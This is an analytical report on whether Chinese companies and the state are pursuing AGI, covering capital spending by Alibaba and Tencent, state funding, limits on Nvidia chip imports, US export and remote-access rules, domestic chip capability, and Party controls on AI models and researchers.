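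The pledge then turned out to be a poor guide to what Alibaba would spend. Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, gives capital expenditure of 67.8 billion yuan for the June quarter and 50.5 billion for the September quarter. At that pace Alibaba would spend about $35 billion a year, twice the pledged rate. (The comparison is slightly generous, since the pledge covered only AI and cloud, while capital expenditure covers the whole group, including its shops.)

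A share of 16% looks less like weak commitment once the size of the companies is taken into account. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Alibaba's entire revenue in the September quarter was $40.5 billion. That is about half of what Amazon spent on capital projects, so Alibaba couldn't have matched Amazon even by spending all its revenue on data centres.

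Alibaba's capital expenditure was 19% of its revenue, up from about 13% a year earlier. Amazon would need annual revenue of about $1.7 trillion, more than any company earns, for its capital expenditure to be that small a share. Amazon is therefore spending more relative to its revenue than Alibaba, but the gap is smaller than the gap in dollars. Tencent's capital expenditure was 39% of its revenue, about twice Alibaba's share and up from 7% a year earlier.

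Chip prices skew the comparison in the opposite direction. Alibaba attributed part of its 60% increase in spending to more expensive chip components. If equipment prices had risen by 20%, for example, the company would have bought only a third more equipment for 60% more money.

Chinese buyers may also get less computing for each dollar. Liang's estimate implies that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the training work of about four Huawei 950 chips. A Chinese company that has to buy from Huawei therefore gets less training per dollar unless Huawei charges a quarter of Nvidia's price or less. If Huawei charged a hypothetical half of Nvidia's price, a dollar would buy half as much training, and spending equal to 16% of Amazon's would buy only about 8% as much. Alibaba, however, can also use chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

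Adjusting for revenue matters more for judging how committed Alibaba is, while adjusting for chip prices matters more for judging what it can build. Most of the gap in dollars is consistent with Alibaba being a smaller company, and it is weak evidence of whether Eddie Wu believes in AGI.

In September 2026 Wu extended the plan, announcing that Alibaba's data centres would exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 (China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, 2026). Two months later he told investors that Alibaba might lower both this target and its capital expenditure, because computing policy had changed greatly around the world (TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Three days before he spoke, Washington had tightened its export controls, including those on data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers.

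This is unusually good evidence about chips, because little else had changed. Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing 53% a year, and Wu kept his target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030. He also said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese chips and their suppliers.

Reports differ about when Alibaba's investment will peak. *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (Yicai Global, 2026) says that Alibaba is already moving past its heaviest period of investment. Rao and TMTPost both report that Wu said investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Their account is more specific and fits better with Caixin's report that Alibaba plans a large expansion of T-Head's production.

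### What the buyers want from the chips

Alibaba has an ordinary commercial reason to spend this much. Wu has said that investment in AI computing can pay for itself within three years, according to Rao. The customers driving Alibaba's cloud growth include internet companies, carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms as well as AI laboratories.

The losses in Alibaba's model business are a little more like a bet on AGI. The unit that combines its research lab with the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. But Alibaba attributes part of the loss to the rising cost of running Qwen for consumers, which is a normal expense for a company trying to win users.

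Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that its new infrastructure was mainly for launching businesses built around AI, though Tencent could also use it to train later models. One of those businesses is WorkBuddy, an AI product for office work. Tencent says more than ten million people use it each day and that they consume over 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That much use would require a lot of chips even if Tencent were not trying to build AGI.

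American companies defend their budgets in much the same way. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says the cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' discussions of their results and found none by Amazon or Google. Amazon's spending is no better proof of a belief in AGI than Tencent's.

American spending is still somewhat stronger evidence of a big bet on AI, because the companies are accepting more financial strain. The combined free cash flow of the four largest American spenders, which is the money left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October, partly because of this spending.

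Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations. A company would commit that much only if it expected demand for computing to stay very high for years. It might expect this because it thinks AGI is coming, or because it thinks every office will use agents.

How a company divides its scarce chips is better evidence of its priorities than the size of its budget. Alibaba will give its own model development and that of its closest partners priority on T-Head's best chips, and will run finished models on a wider mix. Tencent, by contrast, assigned more of its computing power to renting out chips and models in the September quarter. Alibaba seems to care more than Tencent about developing stronger models, which fits Wu's talk of AGI and superintelligence. But this is only weak evidence that Alibaba is pursuing AGI, because better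 models would also bring it more cloud customers.

### State funds

The largest public sum on the Chinese side is the Bank of China's five-year programme of 1 trillion yuan. ChinaTalk converts it to about $140 billion, or $28 billion a year, which would be about 13% of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

Even that comparison is too generous. The bank's programme includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, so companies would have to pay much of the money back. It also covers fields from chips, data and algorithms to the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese name for businesses that use drones and other low-flying aircraft. Adding the $28 billion to corporate spending could also count some money twice, because a company might use a Bank of China loan to build a data centre and then report the same money as capital expenditure.

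ChinaTalk's Believer replied that the Bank of China's chairman had named computing centres in the country's eight official data-centre hubs as a priority. Officials from several ministries attended the launch, along with leaders of China Mobile, Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This suggests that the state wants more computing power, as does the 15th Five-Year Plan, which VandeHei notes devotes a chapter to the subject. But the bank's money is for eight hubs and many industries, and the Skeptic doubted that cautious state banks would risk much of it on AGI research.

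The third state semiconductor fund totals $47 billion, which the four American companies spend in about three weeks. The fund supports chip manufacturing and does not buy computing power for AI developers. It may eventually matter more than the bank's money, since Chinese companies increasingly need Chinese chips.

Unlike Alibaba, the central government could afford a much larger programme. Its choice to spread money thinly is therefore better evidence of doubt that AGI is imminent than Alibaba's smaller budget is.

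### Large clusters and idle chips

ChinaTalk's Skeptic had a stronger argument from how China used its chips than from how much it spent. China was estimated to have added more than a million AI chips in 2024, which could have supplied several clusters of 100,000 chips each, but nobody there had built one. The chips were spread across many smaller clusters, and much of that capacity was idle. The Skeptic concluded that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips, because anyone who believed in AGI would have combined the chips into a large cluster.

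The largest clusters on record support the point about size:

| Cluster or supply | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Industry ministry's target for 2025 | At least 1,024 |
| Cluster exhibited by Sugon, December 2025 | 10,240 |
| DeepSeek's total supply, May 2026, by Liang's estimate | About 20,000 |
| Large American clusters, early 2025 | 100,000 |
| Large American clusters, March 2026 | Hundreds of thousands |

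The last figure comes from Brookings. The chips differ so much in power that the counts are only a rough guide to size, and DeepSeek's chips may not all be in one place. Alibaba and Tencent could also have larger clusters than Sugon showed. Still, all the Chinese examples are far below the American level of early 2025.

Chip counts are even less useful for estimating total computing power, because a million older or weaker chips may do less training than far fewer of Nvidia's latest. Liang's estimate that DeepSeek has a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power covers only one Chinese company, so it can't be used as a national total.

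Later evidence supports only part of the argument about idle chips. Local overbuilding and low use of Chinese cloud services suggest that much capacity sat idle, and Beijing's decision to take back control of data-centre construction suggests that it also saw a problem.

But China can have spare computing capacity in some places and a severe shortage in others. In November 2026 Lau said that Tencent would take longer to train its next model because of the American restrictions, and Wu expected them to affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. Neither seems to have seen the idle chips in small local centres as a solution to the shortage.

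The idle data centers show that local officials planned badly, and perhaps that Beijing saw no urgent need to consolidate, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba lacks belief in AGI.

A shortage of electricity is unlikely to explain China's missing clusters. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. Power is the biggest obstacle to building data centres in the United States, so American companies may want to spend more than the figures show.

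### Lack of belief, chips or capital

Chinese companies might spend less than American ones because they doubt that AGI is near, because they can't get the chips, or because they don't have the money. Each reason would show up somewhat differently in their budgets.

| Main constraint | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Companies with cash and chips decline to build larger clusters; spending follows customers and falls once demand is met | Tencent in 2025; its forecast of lower spending after 2027 |
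| Chips | Plans shrink when controls tighten and grow when supply improves; companies move their best chips to training | Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target; delays to Tencent's next model |
| Capital | Companies borrow or sell shares, and budgets fall when profits or share prices do | Alibaba's share sale; Tencent's move into debt |

Tencent's spending in 2025 is the best evidence for a lack of belief in AGI. Its capital expenditure fell by 24% in the third quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*, and chip supply was limiting its growth in mainland China. But iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* reported that Tencent's managers said they had enough chips for the company's own needs, and that the shortage mainly affected what they could sell to cloud customers. Tencent also had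 102 billion yuan more in cash than in debt, yet it apparently felt no need to train a much larger model.

That explanation has since become weaker. By September 2026 Tencent had gone from a cash surplus to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, while its revenue had grown by only 8% in a year. Its managers had come to value computing power far more than before. They may have come to believe in AGI, but demand for products such as WorkBuddy could also explain the change. Either way, it is now hard to argue that no large Chinese company will bet heavily on AI.

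Capital limits how much Chinese companies can spend, though it does not yet stop them from investing. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) describes the strain in the June quarter. Alibaba then sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI, and its operations and investments together used 34.5 billion yuan of cash in the September quarter. Investors bought the shares, but Alibaba would find it much harder to raise enough to match Amazon, whose yearly capital budget exceeds Alibaba's yearly revenue.

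A shortage of chips explains the limits on Tencent's training since November 2026 better than a lack of belief or money does. Tencent said the new controls would delay its next model, although it could run existing models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But executives have a motive to blame Washington for delays. The evidence from Alibaba is less clear. Wu said it was too early to know how the controls might affect its Qwen models, and that T-Head's chips could already support training very large models. He also cast doubt on the data-centre target he had set two months earlier, though, and he had no obvious reason to do that unless the controls were a serious problem.

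Chinese developers appear to be close behind despite their low spending. VandeHei put the gap at about half a year in September 2026, and in December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models. A company that can stay this close may see little reason to spend as much as Amazon, even if it wants AGI.

The next two years should make it easier to tell which explanation is right. Wu expects T-Head's output to rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, and Lau expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028. Companies that want AGI and have lacked only chips should respond by buying more and training larger models, even if that somewhat reduces their cloud sales. But Tencent currently plans to rely on infrastructure it has already built, spend less and report much better profits from 2028. That would be an odd plan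 for a company that thought AGI was close and chips were the only obstacle.

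## How chip self-reliance conflicts with frontier capability

Chinese officials are partly responsible for the chip shortage that holds back Chinese AI companies. In November 2026, Tencent blamed American controls for the delay to its next model. That month, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is about 30 times DeepSeek's entire supply in May, by Liang Wenfeng's estimate.

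China wants both strong models and independence from foreign chips, so its decisions about particular chips help show which it puts first. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would let its companies buy the best foreign chips available, while one that mainly wanted independence would push them toward weaker domestic chips and accept slower progress. These decisions are better evidence than the wording of plans because each one leaves somebody with less computing power.

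### The H20 and state-funded data centres

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20, which the Trump administration banned and then allowed again in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China then summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions that some American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, so the worry had some basis.

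Other agencies then discouraged purchases. The industry ministry, MIIT, asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance why they needed the H20 when domestic chips were available (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*). Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes official notices that discouraged using the chip most strongly for government and national security work. The notices formally left room for commercial buyers, but H20 sales stopped. In September the cyberspace regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders for tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

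In August 2025, officials also told data centre operators to get at least half their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. By November, new projects with any state funding had to use only domestic chips. Developers of projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would consider projects further along case by case. Reuters could not establish which agency gave the order or whether it covered the whole country (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). The order could affect a lot of construction, since most Chinese data centres have received some state money.

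None of this proves that Beijing would sacrifice much frontier capability, because Huawei already had chips that rivalled the H20 and many state-funded centres were too small to train a leading model. Giving up the H200 would sacrifice more, because it has about six times the performance of the H20 and China has no equivalent for large-scale training.

### Import limits on the H200

After Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, China's planning agency (NDRC) and industry ministry (MIIT) asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they would need, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

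In mid-January, Chinese customs officials told their agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter China. Other officials told technology companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person quoted in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* called the officials' wording "basically a ban for now". The main exception was for research, and Liu gives university laboratories as an example in *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances*. Officials gave no reasons, and Reuters could not tell whether they wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, were still undecided, or wanted leverage over Washington.

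Two weeks later the policy seemed to reverse. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent got permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. DeepSeek got permission too. MIIT and the commerce ministry gave the approvals but left the conditions to the NDRC, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. One condition under discussion would require buyers of foreign chips to buy a quota of domestic ones as well.

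By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, blamed Beijing's wish to protect its own chip industry. Lutnick had a political interest in blaming Beijing, but Reuters' sources had been describing the same obstacle since January.

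Under new terms that emerged in July, China's largest AI companies could import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what they had requested. They could use the chips only to train models on public data, and had to run the finished models on Chinese processors, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026). By November, several large internet companies each had about 10,000.

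A company can train a good model on 10,000 H200s, but American licences are thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips allowed under those licences have to stay outside mainland China.

| Nvidia product | American position, late 2026 | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a weakened data-centre chip | Allowed since mid-2025 | Officials blocked sales in practice from about August 2025 |
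| RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip | Designed to comply with the controls | The cyberspace regulator had orders cancelled in September 2025 |
| H200, a powerful older data-centre chip | Case-by-case licences | About 10,000 each for several large companies |
| RTX PRO 5500, a newer workstation chip | Allowed | Three companies have ordered more than three million |
| B300, a newer data-centre chip | Banned | No legal imports |

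The companies clearly want more chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, although Nvidia designed them for powerful desktop computers. One source in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) said buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so the total probably overstates demand.

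Prices are harder to inflate, and they indicate that some buyers in China were short of the same H200 chips that were waiting in Hong Kong. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server, or about four times what Nvidia charges for the chip alone.

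### What Chinese chips can do

Huawei's Ascend series, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips, can replace them more easily for running large models than for training them. In training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or a faulty chip can hold up all the others. Running a finished model, or inference, is easier to divide. Separate small groups of chips can serve different users, so a company can make up for weak chips by using more of them.

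Reuters' January report describes Nvidia's H200 as far more efficient than Huawei's alternative, the Ascend 910C, for training advanced models at scale. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese processors for inference but tolerates some Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei also cannot get as many chips as it wants. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has limited capacity because American sanctions restrict the equipment it can buy. The most advanced chip factories use machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but the only company that makes these machines, ASML of the Netherlands, cannot sell them to China. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and tends to ruin more chips.

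Memory is another bottleneck. An AI processor wastes time if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Making more processors does not help if this memory runs short. Washington also restricts its sale to China, so Chinese chipmakers depend on progress at the memory company CXMT as well as at SMIC. Trivium China observes that the state has limited ability to speed up progress at either company.

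The remaining problem is software. Most AI developers learned to program Nvidia chips with Nvidia's tools, and their code needs adapting and testing before it works well on an Ascend. They have been reluctant to switch because Nvidia's tools are reliable. Developers find and fix faults in a rival system mainly by using it, which gives Beijing an argument for making companies buy Chinese chips before those chips are as good as Nvidia's.

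Companies have had mixed results training models on Chinese chips. Huawei's 2025 paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reports that the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* therefore overstates the problem when it says that companies like Huawei lack the technology to train large models. But Huawei designs both the chips and their software, so its engineers could solve problems that its customers might not be able to.

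*China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, published while Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips, says that DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

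That failure happened more than a year ago, and Chinese chips have improved since. Liang and Eddie Wu both now talk about very large training runs on domestic chips, which suggests that the question is now more about quantity and cost than about whether such runs are possible. Still, a company that needs four Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip has to get them from factories that are already short of capacity.

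### Self-reliance in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes a full section to self-reliance. It calls for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields:

- integrated circuits
- industrial machine tools
- high-end instruments
- foundational software
- advanced materials
- biomanufacturing

The plan does not define "extraordinary measures", but an article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, compared them with the American CHIPS and Science Act, the Genesis Mission and the European Chips Act, and pointed to legislation, massive subsidies and local production requirements. Trivium China, which quotes the article, thinks officials should read this as permission to move faster and use more tools. It also notes that none of the documents from that year's legislative session openly ordered a sweeping replacement of foreign technology or a huge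 new subsidy programme.

The plan's wording on chips is much stronger than its wording on general AI, which it only proposes to explore. The government work report does not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), but it names semiconductors as a "pillar industry", a status that usually brings subsidies, cheap credit and government orders. This wording suggests that the leadership ranks chips well above AGI, but China would want its own chips anyway because cars, weapons and factories need them. Better chips would also help Chinese companies build AGI, so the plan does not show that Beijing would sacrifice frontier AI capability for chip self-reliance.

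The Chinese state has raised money for a national semiconductor fund in three rounds since 2014. Investors in the third, a $47 billion fund set up in 2024, include the finance ministry and large state banks. Further subsidies could reach 500 billion yuan, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Arcesati. She says the priorities include manufacturing processes in the 3–5 and 7–10 nanometre classes, where smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same space. These sums are far larger than any known funding earmarked for general AI by name. However, money cannot quickly replace equipment that foreign suppliers may not sell.

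### The American rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The US Commerce Department said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get round existing controls, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

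Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting work among them. Since leading American companies train on hundreds of thousands of chips, the rule covers almost any serious attempt to build a frontier model.

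Data centres that already serve Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The US government thinks chips are likely to be diverted through these countries.

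The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips. The estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case, since some data centres may get licences. But even Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model in the world, apparently cannot quickly replace those chips with Chinese ones.

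The rule also undermines Beijing's compromise on the H200. If a company has to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, the obvious place for it is a foreign data centre, and Washington has now restricted those as well.

### Two readings of the same choices

Arcesati calls self-reliance Beijing's top goal, and plenty of evidence since mid-2025 supports her. Officials turned away chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, including one that China could not replace, while those companies were trying to catch up with better-supplied American rivals. On this reading, Beijing values strong models but will let its laboratories fall somewhat further behind to support a domestic chip industry.

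On the other reading, self-reliance is the only safe way to reach the frontier. Washington banned the H20, allowed it, relaxed its position on the H200 and then restricted remote access, all in less than two years. A laboratory that depends on American chips could lose its supply when it needs them most. If China expects that, it makes sense to give Huawei customers now, accept weaker models for a few years, and import Nvidia chips only where there is no substitute. The July terms fit this reading well, as does the view of analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

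A country that expects to be cut off also has a good reason to stockpile, which is a problem for this reading. Washington cannot take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre, and Liang expects Nvidia's chips to last five years. Imports would not necessarily reduce Huawei's sales by much if SMIC's factories already limit what Huawei can sell. A government that expected AGI by 2028 could import all 600,000 chips and subsidise Huawei as well. The Decoder reports that officials instead wanted to stop companies from stockpiling too early.

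Officials may be cautious for reasons unrelated to how much they want AGI. Developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to fix Huawei's software. The rule about public data suggests that the security worry is sincere, but also that officials think they can manage the risk. Beijing may also be holding back approvals as leverage in negotiations, since Trump and Xi were due to meet again in November.

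These reasons are easier to accept if AGI is at least several years away. A delay of two or three years would then do little harm, and the benefits of a reliable domestic chip supply could eventually far outweigh it. If AGI were close, the same delay could make China lose the race. Beijing's chip policy is therefore compatible with wanting AGI eventually, but it is strong evidence that China is not trying to get there as fast as it can. The government could let in the chips stored in Hong Kong without a new factory or a scientific breakthrough, but by early November it had not done so.

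## How Party control limits or drives the pursuit of AGI

Officials limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips partly for security reasons, and the Communist Party's concern for its own security might also hold back AGI. The Party tolerates no rival centre of power in China, and AI that could do all mental work might escape its control or give enormous power to whoever owned it. According to this argument, the Party would therefore not want a technology it could not govern.

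The Party could fear what models say to the public, the power of the companies that own them, or unrest among people who lose their jobs to AI. Each fear calls for different controls, some of which barely affect research.

### What models may say

Chinese regulators check a chatbot's company, its training data and a sample of its answers, because nobody can review every answer in advance. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

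A technical standard issued in February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a second list. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics.

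*2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) quotes a count of 748 generative AI services registered nationally by the end of 2025. The count comes from a ChatGPT answer, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests registration has become routine.

Approval was slow in 2023, and Baidu could not open its chatbot ERNIE to everyone until 31 August. But Baidu kept improving the model while it waited, and announced version 3.5 in June. The interim measures allow this because they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. The CAC's April 2023 draft had also covered research and development, but officials narrowed it within three months. That change is good evidence that they wanted to control what reached the public without delaying work inside laboratories.

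Political training also seems to cost a model little of its ability. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning barely changed. If censorship had badly damaged R1's reasoning, removing it should have raised the scores. (The experiment cannot show what a model loses when developers filter its data before training.)

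Registration may work less well for future systems. Liang Wenfeng expects continual learning to come next, and a model that keeps learning could pass its test in March and give quite different answers by June. Regulators would then have to test it continually or restrict what it learns, and such restrictions would interfere with the ability that Liang thinks leads to AGI.

For now, regulators appear relaxed about new models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026, notes that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking or biology. But developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, so some approvals may happen privately.

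### Who owns the models, and who may leave

The Party has repeatedly asserted its authority over private technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a finance company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. In 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had just listed in New York. That same year a state-linked firm took a 1% stake and a board seat in an important ByteDance subsidiary. These actions give AI founders good reason to keep officials informed, but not necessarily to build weaker models.

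The crackdown may have made the state more careful. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, thinks Xi learned from it that he cannot rely on the state to produce the breakthroughs needed to keep up in AI. Schneider expects tighter regulation and small state shareholdings rather than nationalisation. That would leave the companies' research ambitions largely intact, though a founder could no longer expect to control AGI without the Party.

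Officials also try to keep researchers and technology in the country. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began to examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

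Limits of this kind can slow research, since scientists learn from colleagues abroad and start-ups may lose foreign investors or buyers. But a government that wanted less frontier research would have little reason to stop its researchers from leaving. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes researchers as "human infrastructure" that the state plans, subsidises and steers to particular places, much as it does power plants and data centres. On this view, the travel limits help the state keep the researchers it has invested in.

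### Jobs and unrest

Mass unemployment could threaten the Party even if every chatbot gave approved answers. Fear of unemployment should make officials cautious about adopting AI before it makes them cautious about developing it, because a model that stays in a laboratory replaces very few workers. Yet Beijing promotes adoption harder than any other part of AI. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained publicly about robotaxis in 2024, and the vehicles have since spread to many more cities.

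Officials have mostly tried to soften AI's effects on workers. In December 2025, Beijing's municipal labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker after automating his job with AI. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace people but do not restrict the training of better models. Fear of unrest would give leaders a much stronger reason for restraint if they expected AGI to take most office jobs within a few years.

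### The reported plan to restrict foreign access

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Future models might be available only inside China, or not to the public at all. ChinaTalk connects the discussion to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so skilled at finding software flaws that the White House became alarmed and set up what amounts to a licensing system. Zhipu's Tang Jie said in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year.

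Four ChinaTalk contributors disagreed about what Beijing would do with a powerful model. Schneider saw a 65% chance of a staged release, starting with selected users such as ministries and trusted companies. He argued that the benefits of releasing it openly would be spread thinly, while the harm would fall on security services, which do not want dissidents and criminals to have the same hacking tools. A colleague, noting that Kimi K3 had come out "without any fuss", thought an ordinary open release was just as likely as a staged one.

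Three of the four thought the least likely outcome was that the state would keep the model for itself, but Irene Zhang thought this the most likely, at 45%. She pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects and the difficulty of knowing which chips are in a data centre or what they are being used for. She acknowledged that a secret laboratory would still need well-known researchers, of whom there are few.

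The reported plan had not closed off Chinese models by early December, when anyone could still download Moonshot's best model. Closing them off would not necessarily reduce what Chinese laboratories can build. Companies would lose foreign users and some revenue, but ministries could become their customers instead. China would then look further behind than it is, because outsiders judge its progress mostly by the models its companies release.

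### Chen Yixin's essay

The most detailed recent statement of the security services' view comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese finance site, reproduces the passage in which he names six dangers:

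1. **Political security:** "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. **Cyberattacks:** models such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit flaws in critical systems.
3. **Espionage and leaks:** foreign agencies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign AI products.
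4. **Unequal development:** countries that lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. **Social governance:** opaque or biased algorithms make decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. **War:** AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

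Chen lists neither unemployment nor the loss of human control over AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he does not mention human extinction, which American AI executives had spent the previous week discussing. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he also did not mention the calls Anthropic and OpenAI had just made for slower work on frontier models. These omissions are only moderately informative, because a minister of state security can be expected to write about enemies and is not responsible for jobs. Other Party writers take loss of control seriously, as the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion shows.

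Five of Chen's six dangers come largely from what adversaries might do with AI. If China slowed down, foreign agencies would still have Mythos, and Chinese defenders would have weaker tools against it. The list therefore gives the Party reasons both to control AI at home and to catch up.

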